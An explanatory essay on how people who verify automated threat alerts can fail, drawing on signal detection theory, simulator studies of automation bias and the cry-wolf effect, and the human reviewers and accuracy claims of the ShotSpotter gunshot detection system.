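# How AI threat alerts affect the people who check them

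## Alerts, verifiers and the two ways a check can fail

In many systems that look for danger, a machine monitors a stream of events and raises an alert when one resembles a threat. A person then looks at the evidence and decides whether the alert is right before anyone acts on it. For example, gunshot detection services have reviewers who listen to recordings of suspected shots. Hospital software warns of harmful drug combinations or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to an infection), and a doctor or nurse decides what to do.

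An alert is a machine's signal that a threat or problem may be present and needs a person's attention. The verifier is the person whose job is to confirm or reject it. Engineers and lawmakers say there is a "human in the loop" when a machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it.

Verifiers check alerts because detectors make mistakes. The check helps only if the verifier's mistakes differ from the machine's, and there is some reason to doubt that they will, since the verifier usually learns of the alert before looking at the evidence. A verifier who knows that a computer has reported a gun may see one in a blurred picture. The check may also fail because the verifier has cleared two hundred false alerts that week and hardly looks at the picture. The EU's data protection supervisor warned in a briefing on human oversight that adding a person to an automated decision "does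 not inherently ensure better outcomes" (EDPS, 2025).

Bag screening at a subway entrance is an everyday example. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students act as screeners. In one version, software examined each X-ray image, displayed "Danger" or "Safe" below it and drew a red rectangle around any item it identified as forbidden. The student had nine seconds to decide. A screener can fail in two ways, by confirming a false alert about an umbrella, which delays a passenger needlessly, or by overruling a correct alert about a knife. In another version, the software hid every image it judged safe and the student rechecked only the rest, so the student could not catch a knife that the software missed. Many alert systems work this way.

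### Outcomes, rates and thresholds

A verdict from a machine or a person has one of four outcomes. If the event is a real threat, a verdict of "threat" is a hit and "no threat" is a miss. If the event is harmless, "threat" is a false alarm and "no threat" is a correct rejection. The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real threats flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events flagged.

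An alert's precision (in medicine, its positive predictive value) is the probability that it is true, measured as the share of alerts that turn out to be real threats. Neither rate measures this. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real threats among all the events examined. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known illustration from breast cancer screening. A mammogram finds 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians often give the hit rate when asked for the precision.

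Hits and false alarms tend to rise and fall together, which makes either one hard to interpret alone. Signal detection theory, a method of analysing such decisions that dates from the 1940s, deals with this by splitting a verdict into two parts. It supposes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence for a threat. Real threats give more on average, but the amounts vary, and a faint threat can look less alarming than an odd but harmless event. The observer picks a cut-off and says "threat" to whatever exceeds it. Discrimination is how well the person can tell threats from harmless events, whatever their readiness to say yes. The response threshold is the cut-off itself, or how much evidence the person demands before saying "threat". An analyst can work out both from the two rates:

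discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing. A negative c means the threshold is lenient, and a positive c means it is strict.

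*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) shows why the hit rate alone misleads. People who watch a screen for rare targets catch fewer of them as time passes. They will also raise more false alarms if their discrimination has worsened, but fewer if they have only become stricter about what they report. Only the false alarms can therefore distinguish the two causes. The same is true when a verifier begins to confirm fewer alerts.

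### A million events

Suppose a detector screens a million events, of which 1,000 are real threats. It flags 95% of the threats and 5% of the harmless events, producing 950 correct alerts and 49,950 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 950 / 50,900, or about 1.9% (one in 54).

Suppose all of these alerts go to a verifier. A neutral verifier confirms 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. A primed verifier, who is more inclined to see a threat because of the alert, confirms 98% of the real alerts and 40% of the false ones. A dismissive verifier confirms 50% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones.

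| Verifier | Threats confirmed | Threats rejected | False alarms confirmed | Precision after the check | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 855 | 95 | 4,995 | 14.6% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Primed | 931 | 19 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 2.31 | −0.90 |
| Dismissive | 475 | 475 | 999 | 32.2% | 2.05 | +1.03 |

The neutral verifier, who gets nine verdicts in ten right, still confirms almost six false alarms for every real threat. The primed verifier catches 76 more threats than the neutral one but confirms 14,985 more false alarms, about 197 for each extra threat. The dismissive verifier confirms nearly 4,000 fewer false alarms than the neutral one but misses 380 more threats. The dismissive verifier's confirmations are the most likely of the three to be correct, so an organisation that counted only wasted responses would rate this verifier best. In all three cases, the detector itself misses another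 50 threats.

The detector in this example is good, but its precision is low because the base rate is low. The base rate also matters when interpreting laboratory studies, where threats are usually common. In Zhou's study of students, 30% of the bags contained forbidden items. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which half of the products were faulty and the better of two alarms had a precision of 90%. If only one item in a thousand were a threat, an alarm with the same hit and false-alarm rates (90% and 10%) would have a precision just under 1%.

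### How far an alert should move the verifier

A verifier who says "threat" more readily after an alert is not necessarily making a mistake. If the detector is any good, the alert is evidence, and ignoring it would be an error too. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out how large the adjustment should be. They express the threshold as a likelihood ratio, β: how many times more probable the verifier's evidence must be under a real threat than under a harmless event. The best threshold is

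β* = [(1 − p) / p] × U

where p is the probability of a threat and U is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, each measured against the correct verdict. With equal costs and a base rate of one in a thousand, a person working without a detector should say "threat" only when the evidence favours it by 999 to 1. The detector in the example flags a real threat 19 times as often as a harmless event (95% against 5%). Its alert should therefore cut the verifier's threshold by a factor of 19, to about 53. If the verifier also sees events that the detector passed over, its silence should raise the threshold by the same factor, to about 19,000.

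The best threshold also depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 53 times as bad, the best threshold after an alert is 1, which is the neutral verifier's threshold. The dismissive verifier's threshold would be right if a miss were about six times as bad, and the primed verifier's if it were about 420 times as bad. For a bomb on a train, 420 may not be absurd. A high confirmation rate is therefore poor evidence of priming, which means that an alert changes how a verifier interprets evidence, or how readily they see a threat, more than the alert's track record justifies. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

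Meyer and Kuchar also calculate the most that the second stage can add. A person and a detector that each have a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together. If the detector's d′ is 2 and the person's is still 1, the pair reaches 2.06, hardly better than the detector alone. These figures assume that the person weighs the alert perfectly and that the two make their errors independently. The second assumption is optimistic when both look at the same image. A verifier who gives a weak alarm too much weight can do worse than with no alarm, and one who gives a strong alarm too little weight can do worse than the machine alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to underweight good alarms and overweight worthless ones.

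### Names for the failures

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves and checking other evidence too little. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition that describes the machine's cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking", meaning that the person uses the alert as a shortcut instead of looking. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, divide the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert or recommendation, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An omission error requires a verifier who could have noticed the problem anyway, so a bag screener can make one only if the software lets them see the images it marks "Safe".

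The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many false alarms. Alert fatigue occurs when people receive too many alerts of little use and dismiss them, often unread. The two overlap, but accurate alerts can also cause fatigue if they are of no use, as when software warns a doctor about a drug interaction that the doctor has already allowed for. In the worked example, someone who rejected every alert without opening it would be right 98% of the time, so either habit could easily form.

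### Three effects of an alert and how to separate them

An alert can give the verifier information that they should use. It can also lower their threshold for reporting a threat more than that information justifies, or change what they perceive, so that the same grey shape in an X-ray image looks more like a blade.

To separate these effects, an experimenter needs verdicts on the same items with and without an alert, and some of the alerts must be wrong. If every alert is right, a person who agrees with every alert gets full marks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* uses a design like this, in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs for simulated patients with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* also compares wrong computer prompts with no prompt, and computes d′ and c from the answers.

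Suppose alerts appear on some threats and some harmless items. If people then confirm more of the threats but no more of the harmless items, their discrimination has improved. The alert may have pointed them to the right part of the image or made them look harder; Meyer and Kuchar mention one experiment whose data suggested that people discriminate differently when an alert is present. If people confirm more of both, their threshold for confirming has dropped. Some of that drop is legitimate, because people who treat the alert as evidence need less evidence from the image. The experimenter has to compare the drop with the one justified by the alert's track record and the consequences of errors (a factor of 19 for the detector above), and count any excess as priming.

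Yes-or-no answers cannot show whether that excess lies in judgement or in perception. Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, point out that a lower threshold and a stronger impression of the evidence are mathematically equivalent in signal detection theory, so they varied when a cue arrived. Thirty people saw 30 striped patches in quick succession and judged whether they tilted left or right on average. The cue, which was right two times in three, came either before the patches or half a second after them, too late to alter what the person had seen. The late cues shifted people's answers more than the early ones did (a difference in the decision criterion, c, of 0.82 against 0.46), with no detectable difference in discrimination. Bang and Rahnev concluded that the expectation had affected the decision but not perception.

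Other cues do seem to change what people see. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) asked people to adjust a patch on the screen until it matched what they had just seen. Across experiments with 505 participants, making targets more common or penalising misses changed how readily people reported seeing anything. A small circle that flashed on the target's side of the screen just beforehand changed how strong the target looked. A security alert may well have both effects, since it makes a threat more likely and often comes with a box that draws the eye to one spot. That is an extrapolation from faint striped patches, and Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues leave more complex images to future work. The distinction still matters for remedies, because a supervisor can ask a verifier to demand more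 evidence, but it is much harder to change what the verifier sees.

### Why agreement with the machine proves little

The easiest thing to measure about a verifier is how often they agree with the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI and found that eight used this measure. They object that it doesn't account for whether the advice was right.

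A verifier's agreement rate alone does not show how carefully they check alerts. Suppose that 95% of a detector's alerts are real. A perfect verifier would agree with 95% of them, and someone who confirms every alert without reading it would agree with 100%. A rate of 97% could come from a careful verifier who errs slightly toward caution or from one who barely looks. A low rate is also ambiguous. The neutral verifier in the worked example confirms 11.5% of alerts. Someone who confirmed 11.5% at random would have the same agreement rate but would catch about 109 threats instead of 855.

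A verifier who agrees with an alert may not have been influenced by it, since they might have said "threat" anyway. Von Felten and colleagues therefore exclude cases in which the person's first verdict already matched the machine's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds the same exclusion into its definition of reliance, which is the probability that a person ends up with the machine's answer, given that their own answer was different. Over-reliance means accepting the machine's answer in those disagreements more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. A person can also accept it exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but in the wrong cases, and Guo and colleagues count that loss separately, as a failure of discrimination. Better information about the machine's accuracy might correct over-reliance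 but do little to improve discrimination.

All of this requires knowing what the person would have said alone. One way to find out is to use an independent first judgment, which the verifier records before seeing the machine's answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequence like this. Another way is to give the same cases to two groups, one with advice and one without. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for some of its data and calculates, separately for right and wrong advice, how far the advised group moved toward the machine's answer as a share of the distance it could have moved. Comparing groups doesn't disrupt how people usually work, but it yields only averages. A first judgment shows when individuals change their minds, though people may be slower to give up an answer they have committed to. It also differs from how most verifiers work, since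 a reviewer who opens a recording because the machine flagged it already knows the machine's answer.

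## Simulator experiments on false alarms and misses

Much of what researchers know about people and imperfect alerts comes from flight simulators and similar laboratory tasks, where the experimenter decides when the machine will be wrong. The results seem to contradict each other. In some experiments, people acted on false alerts and overlooked events the machine had not flagged. In others, people who had experienced many false alarms responded slowly to the next alert or ignored it.

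### Students with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on obedience to a faulty automated aid in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

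Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave the right instruction on 88, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid made an average of 2.44 omission errors, meaning they missed 41% of the six silent events. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student obeyed none, and 23% obeyed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which draws on an interview with Skitka, gives the same rates. The discussion in the NASA report gives the aided group's accuracy on the silent events as 65%, but 2.44 misses in six is an accuracy of 59%.

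Skitka counted commission errors only in the aided group, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. But the group totals imply that the unaided students handled those six events almost perfectly.

Even so, the aid raised the overall score from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. People gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, about two fewer on the events where it was silent, and about four fewer on those where it gave wrong instructions. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the errors are. If each mistake on the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong had been twice as bad as an ordinary one, the aid would have done net harm.

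The students also added little as a check on the machine. Someone who followed every instruction and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The aided students, who had perfect instruments, averaged less than one point more. They corrected some of the aid's failures but made errors on nearly as many of the events it had handled correctly.

A second person did not help. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared individuals with two-person crews on the same task and found no significant difference in either type of error. (Teaching students about both errors beforehand reduced only their obedience to wrong instructions.)

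### Pilots and the false fire warning

Even professional pilots, who know what their instruments mean, can act on a false alarm. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the warning system reported an engine fire that did not exist. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help to confirm a real fire.

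On a questionnaire after the flight, when they had time to think, the pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had therefore shut down the engine on less evidence than they thought necessary. An outside observer could still defend the shutdown, because a large airliner can fly with one engine off and a real fire might spread.

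The account of this trial describes no comparison group that flew without the warning, so it cannot show how much the message changed the pilots' behaviour. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots in the 1998 study and a later one with crews falsely remembered seeing several other signs of fire. They gave these signs as their reason for shutting down the engine. Mosier calls this a phantom memory, attributes it to people's tendency to see what they expect to see, and suggests that experience can make it worse.

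That may be right, but the pilots described their memories after they had acted. They may have misread the instruments at the time, or they may have looked only at the alert and filled in the reasons later, so their memories cannot show whether an alert changes what people perceive. The memories do give investigators a reason to be careful with a verifier's account, because someone may sincerely say they confirmed an alert against other evidence when they did not.

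Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier infers that accountability encourages closer analysis, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

### The cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book on false alarms in 1984. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, cite his work alongside later experiments that found a cry-wolf effect. This effect can set in fairly abruptly. Getty and colleagues found in 1995 that most responses were quick when at least 39% of alerts were real, but people clearly slowed down when only 25% were.

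Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people respond to alerts. They gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alerts, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alerts that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. For example, students whose alerts were true a quarter of the time responded to roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alerts or none.

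Matching sounds reasonable, but it makes poor use of the track record. Suppose that a student has no way to tell true alerts from false ones and that both kinds of error cost the same. If a share p of the alerts is true, matching produces the right response to this share of them:

p² + (1 − p)²

Matching is right 62.5% of the time whether p is 75% or 25%. Answering every alert would be right 75% of the time when p is 75%, and so would ignoring every alert when p is 25%. A student who matches at 25% also leaves three-quarters of the real threats unanswered, because they are choosing which alerts to answer more or less at random. Ignoring every alert would leave all the real threats unanswered, so matching looks better if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but answering every alert might then be better still.

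A verifier can usually check an alert against a recording, an image or a chart. Manzey and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments with 256 participants, who ran a simulated quality-control task with an alert system while doing other work. The precision of the alerts ranged from 10% to 90%. When people could not check the alerts, most of them left a significant number unanswered once precision fell to 50% or below. When they could check the underlying data, though this took time away from another task, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. Much of the effect therefore seems to be a way of coping with uncertainty, which people give up when they have a practical way to check.

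The alerts' track records partly explain why these findings differ from Skitka's. People obeyed her aid, whose instructions were right 94% of the time. In the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, where people neglected alerts that were often wrong, the most reliable alerts were right 75% of the time and the least reliable 25%. Manzey and colleagues add that precisions below 50% are much more common in real workplaces. The detector in the previous section's worked example had a precision of 1.9%, well below even their worst condition. If track record were all that mattered, a verifier using such a detector would be more likely to dismiss real threats than to confirm false ones.

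### Compliance and reliance

A machine can be wrong when it is silent as well as when it alerts, but precision measures only the alerts. Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance, which means acting when the alert sounds, and reliance, which means relaxing or taking no action when it is silent. Skitka's students complied too much when they obeyed wrong instructions, and relied too much when they missed events the aid had not announced. Meyer argued that the two behaviours are independent, and that false alarms should mainly reduce compliance while misses should mainly reduce reliance.

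Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave people a tracking task and a monitoring task, with an aid prone either to false alarms or to misses. False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, and they hurt overall performance more than misses did. One possible reason is that false alarms interrupt people for nothing, whereas misses can pass unnoticed. People might then lose faith in the whole system after false alarms because they had noticed more of its errors.

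In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by making the two types of error equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. People complied more with the aid prone to misses and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms, as Meyer's theory predicts. A smaller spillover of the kind Dixon and colleagues found is still possible, because comparing two faulty aids shows only which one people complied with or relied on more.

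Participants also rated their trust in the aid on several scales, and trust fell by a similar amount with both types of error. A general loss of trust therefore cannot explain why compliance and reliance moved in opposite directions. Participants apparently learned whether the alerts or the silences were less dependable. A manager who surveyed verifiers about their trust in a detector could easily miss this, because two teams might give it the same rating while one ignored its alerts and the other watched anxiously when it was silent.

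The distinction also affects how designers should tune a detector. They often set it to flag anything remotely suspicious, because a miss looks like the worse error. This gives people good reason to relax when it flags nothing, but it also produces the false alarms that make them comply less. The loss of compliance is what matters for a verifier who sees only flagged events, while reliance matters for someone who sees everything, such as a radiologist reading a scan on which the AI has marked nothing.

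### Limited attention or a sensible response

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that both omission and commission errors come from limited attention. A person with several tasks must give something less attention, and tends to choose whatever the machine appears to be handling. They held that experts make these errors as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent them. Another view is that people are responding sensibly to the machine's track record and the time checking takes. Someone with other work to do should not spend much time checking a machine that is almost always right.

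There is good evidence that people adjust roughly as the second view predicts. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments and found that people were more likely to act on alerts without checking them when precision was higher. They also relied more on silence when it was more often correct, and checked other information more when the machine performed worse. In Schuler's own experiments, participants learned from feedback after each event and moved towards the best strategy he could calculate. They accepted some loss of accuracy in detecting threats to give more attention to a tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found a similar trade-off among student pilots, who complied less as false alerts became more common and did better at the tracking task that stood in for flying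 the aircraft.

Other results fit less well with the idea that people weigh the downsides of each response. In their third experiment, Manzey and colleagues made each check more laborious, but this did not discourage checking and bring back the cry-wolf effect, as that idea predicts. Adding another task in the fourth experiment did change people's responses. Mosier describes a study in which pilots who met contradictory information took longer and checked more, as they should, but searched less thoroughly and diagnosed problems less accurately under time pressure. Perhaps people weigh extra work and time pressure like any other downside, and the two explanations overlap. Even so, it is odd that making checks more laborious made so little difference.

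Neither explanation fits Skitka's students well. On average they underrated the aid, thinking that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, and nearly all of them remembered that it was fallible. They also did not visibly use the attention they saved, since their joystick tracking was no better than that of the students without the aid and they found the work just as difficult. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). The article in Aviation Today likens reliance on a computer to the way people make less effort when they share a job with others. The correlation fits that account but cannot establish it, because the students answered the questionnaire after the task and may have been explaining their own errors.

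An alert system's track record seems to be the main influence on whether people tend to obey or dismiss its alerts, and competing work affects how much they check first. Track record does not fully explain the pilots who shut down an engine on evidence that they themselves considered inadequate, because people who were only responding sensibly to it would act as they say they should.

### Rare threats and frequent failures

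The simulators' main weakness as a guide to security work is that events in them happen too often. Skitka's eight flights lasted about 67 minutes in total, and the aid failed 12 times, or once every five or six minutes. The students therefore had much more reason to keep checking than someone whose detector has been right for a year, so the experiment may understate how much people come to depend on a very reliable machine. On the other hand, the students were working for course credit, and people might check more carefully if a mistake could kill someone.

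Frequent events also give people a chance to learn. The participants in Schuler's experiments adjusted because they found out after each event whether the machine had been right. Many verifiers rarely find out, especially when they reject an alert and nobody investigates further, so they may not adjust in the same way.

Researchers cannot easily fix this by making threats rarer. Skitka's 80 students faced 8,000 events in total. If one event in a thousand had been a real threat, they would have seen about eight threats, far too few to measure a miss rate in each group. The false fire warning was closer to a rare emergency, and the pilots were professionals, but one warning per pilot gives little evidence of how they would respond after many false ones.

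The evidence in these tasks was also unusually clear. A student who looked at a gauge knew at once whether the aid was wrong, so the errors mostly show that people failed to look or gave the gauge too little weight. A verifier with a blurred image or a faint recording can check it carefully and still be unsure. The alert might then affect how they interpret it, which an experiment with perfect gauges cannot measure.

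Accidents show that similar errors happen outside the laboratory. Schuler lists the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty among incidents in which people used imperfect automation inappropriately. But we can't calculate an error rate from accident reports, because they seldom record when someone caught the machine's mistake in time. Romeo and Conti also note in their review that little research has yet been done in workplaces that use modern AI.

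## Gunshot detection: reviewers who confirm the sound and officers who are sent

People who check reports of gunfire seldom have evidence as clear as the gauges in Skitka's simulator. Reviewers work from a few seconds of sound and officers from what they find on a dark street, and they often never learn whether they were right.

The most widely used commercial system is ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, a company that was also called ShotSpotter until 2023. New York's police still use it, under a policy they updated in February 2026. Detroit's council narrowly renewed it in June (Kinchen, 2026, *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*). Chicago dropped it, but voters there backed a return to gunshot detection in November (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). The council then gave the city's procurement chief 30 days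 to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

### From a bang to a patrol car

SoundThinking attaches microphones to light poles and similar structures, usually 15 to 20 per square mile, according to *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023). Max, who works for the Cook County Public Defender's office in Chicago, is a critic of the system. The microphones react to sharp, sudden sounds. In New York, at least three must pick up the same sound before the system sends the company a recording of it, with one second on either side, according to the NYPD's *ShotSpotter* (2026).

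The system locates the sound by comparing when it reached each microphone, a method called multilateration. If the sound reached microphone B later than microphone A by a time Δt, then

distance from source to B − distance from source to A = v × Δt

where v is the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. A delay of one second therefore means that the source was about 340 metres closer to A. One pair of microphones narrows the source down to a curve, and a third microphone gives more curves, which cross at or near the source. Buildings make this harder, because a sound that bounces off a wall travels further. If an echo reaches a microphone a tenth of a second late, the calculation is off by 34 metres, and New York's contract expects the company to place shots within 25 metres.

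Software then classifies the sound as gunfire or something else. The company keeps the details of this process secret. Max lists firecrackers, backfiring cars, nail guns and helicopters among the causes of past false alerts. A reviewer at one of the company's centres listens to the recording, looks at its waveform (a graph of the sound) and either publishes an alert or dismisses the sound. The reviewer can reverse the software's classification in either direction.

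Police receive the location and the number of shots, and sometimes a warning of several shooters or an automatic weapon. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* reports that in June 2023, on average, the alert went out 43 seconds after the sound and the first officers arrived 3 minutes and 50 seconds later. Officers look for victims, witnesses, shell casings and anything else that would confirm a shooting.

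A reviewer checks the machine's alert, and an officer then checks the reviewer's judgment. The officer might reasonably think the matter is already settled, since a trained person has listened to the recording. NYPD's *ShotSpotter* (2021) encouraged that view by describing the system as alerting officers to "confirmed gunfire incidents". The department changed the phrase to "possible gunfire incidents" in the 2026 version.

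### What the reviewers go by

For years the company left the checking to local dispatchers and police, then added its own reviewers in 2011. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about the system, explained in court that it sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen".

Much of what outsiders know about the reviewers comes from a confidential 19-page operations document that the Associated Press obtained for *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* (January 2023). Reviewers consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire, whether its waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". They also look at how many sensors picked up the sound and which direction it came from. If the recording sounds enough like gunfire, they may let that override everything else. SoundThinking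 explains that fireworks often make a small bang and then a loud one, while several shots from one gun are about equally loud.

These criteria leave a lot to judgement. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics at Montana State University, told the Associated Press that some recordings are obviously gunshots but others are just a series of pings, and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot". A reviewer's expectations probably matter most with these ambiguous recordings.

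The reviewer also has little time, because the company aims to classify each sound and alert police in less than a minute. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, told the Associated Press that this pressure makes mistakes more likely. But time pressure alone does not explain why reviewers would err toward confirming gunfire, since a hurried reviewer could just as easily dismiss a real shot.

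In the document, a section titled "Adopting a New York State of Mind" deals more directly with the response threshold. New York's police had asked the company to stop labelling alerts "probable gunfire" and to classify every sound as either gunfire or not. The document presents this as a way to train reviewers to be decisive. Experts told the Associated Press that this guidance, combined with the time limit, could push reviewers to call a sound gunfire on weak evidence.

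The opposite could also happen. A reviewer who took "100% certainty" literally would dismiss every doubtful sound, so there would be fewer false alarms and more misses. Comparing the number of alerts before and after the change would help show whether reviewers confirmed or dismissed the doubtful sounds, but the Associated Press doesn't report those numbers. In either case, officers lose information, because a reviewer who is only fairly sure can no longer tell them so.

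Accounts of the reviewers' qualifications differ in emphasis. Greene testified that the company likes to hire musicians and former soldiers and police officers, and that trainees listen to hundreds of samples and visit rifle ranges. Max points to job advertisements that asked for customer service skills and a year's professional experience, preferably in a call centre. Max also cites testimony that new reviewers get two to six weeks of mentoring. Fingerprint examiners, by comparison, train for one to two years.

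### Agreement with the machine and the Williams case

In 2021 the company told the Associated Press that its reviewers agreed with the machine's classification more than 90% of the time, and said it employed them for the 10% of cases in which they disagreed. It did not answer when reporters later asked whether the figure was still accurate.

Like any agreement rate, this one does not show how carefully the reviewers listen. It also does not show whether they more often add alerts or remove them. Suppose that the software classifies 300 of 1,000 sounds as gunfire and the reviewers reverse 100 of its classifications. They will publish 200 alerts if all their reversals change gunfire to something else, and 400 if all of them change something else to gunfire. The agreement rate is 90% in both cases, but police get twice as many alerts in the second.

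We know the details of one case in which a reviewer overruled the software. In 2020 prosecutors in Chicago charged Michael Williams with murder, alleging that he had shot a man inside his car. They used ShotSpotter data as evidence. The software had classified the sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, but a reviewer quickly relabelled it a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

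It is unclear whether the reviewer raised a false alarm, because the dismissal did not establish what the microphones had recorded. Someone had shot the man, and the sound may have been that shot. The case does show that a reviewer can decide that a sound is a threat when the machine has firmly classified it as harmless. Automation bias would have led the reviewer to accept "firecracker", so if the reviewer was wrong, the cause was the sound itself or the reviewer's own readiness to hear a gun.

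Guidance from the time of the document allowed reviewers to consider a "high confidence" rating from the software. The company stopped showing them this rating in June 2022, saying it wanted to prioritise information more closely related to accurate assessment. That should reduce the software's influence on reviewers, but they still don't make an independent first judgment if they start from its classification. The New York City Comptroller describes the purpose of the review as confirming or changing that classification.

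### What the accuracy figures measure

SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate and that only 0.5% of its alerts are false. To support this, the company commissioned Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which covers 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021. Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.69%. It also found that in 0.36% of cases, clients had reported a gunfire alert as false and the company had accepted this.

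The accuracy figures depend on police departments noticing and reporting possible errors, which the company then investigates and either confirms or rejects. If nobody reports an alert as wrong, it counts as correct. Edgeworth tested whether departments that rarely report errors had distorted the result, by excluding them or by assuming that they reported as often as a client at the 5th or 10th percentile. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this test compares those departments with others that report only slightly more often, so it would not reveal a problem that nearly all departments share, such as being unable to tell that an alert was false.

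New York's records suggest that false alerts are more common than the company claims. In June 2023, police classified 47 of 940 alerts, or 5%, as unfounded, a category for cases such as firecrackers. That is ten times the company's figure of 0.5%, and it counts only alerts that officers positively judged false. One month in one city cannot give a national rate, and the company might have disputed some of the 47.

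Software specialists Matthews, Murray and Dean argue in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (2022) that customers' error reports cannot replace testing, because an alert that turned up no evidence affects the accuracy rate only if police report it as an error. They want independent testers to follow an engineering standard that government agencies already apply to critical software.

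*Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), written by company employees, uses a live-fire test that Pittsburgh's police conducted. *Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification* (2026) mentions a field evaluation with an overall success rate of 80%, which varied considerably by type of firearm, but adds that there is remarkably little independently verified information about accuracy. Live-fire tests can show how often the system detects real shots, but testers would have to include other sounds to find out how often reviewers mistake them for shots.

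Nobody appears to have published a blind test of the reviewers, in which they classify sounds whose source only the testers know. The company could run one without much difficulty by slipping recordings of known gunshots, fireworks and nail guns into the reviewers' normal work, each with a correct machine classification, a wrong one or none. The reviewers' answers could then be used to calculate how well they distinguish gunshots from other sounds and how much evidence they need before confirming one.

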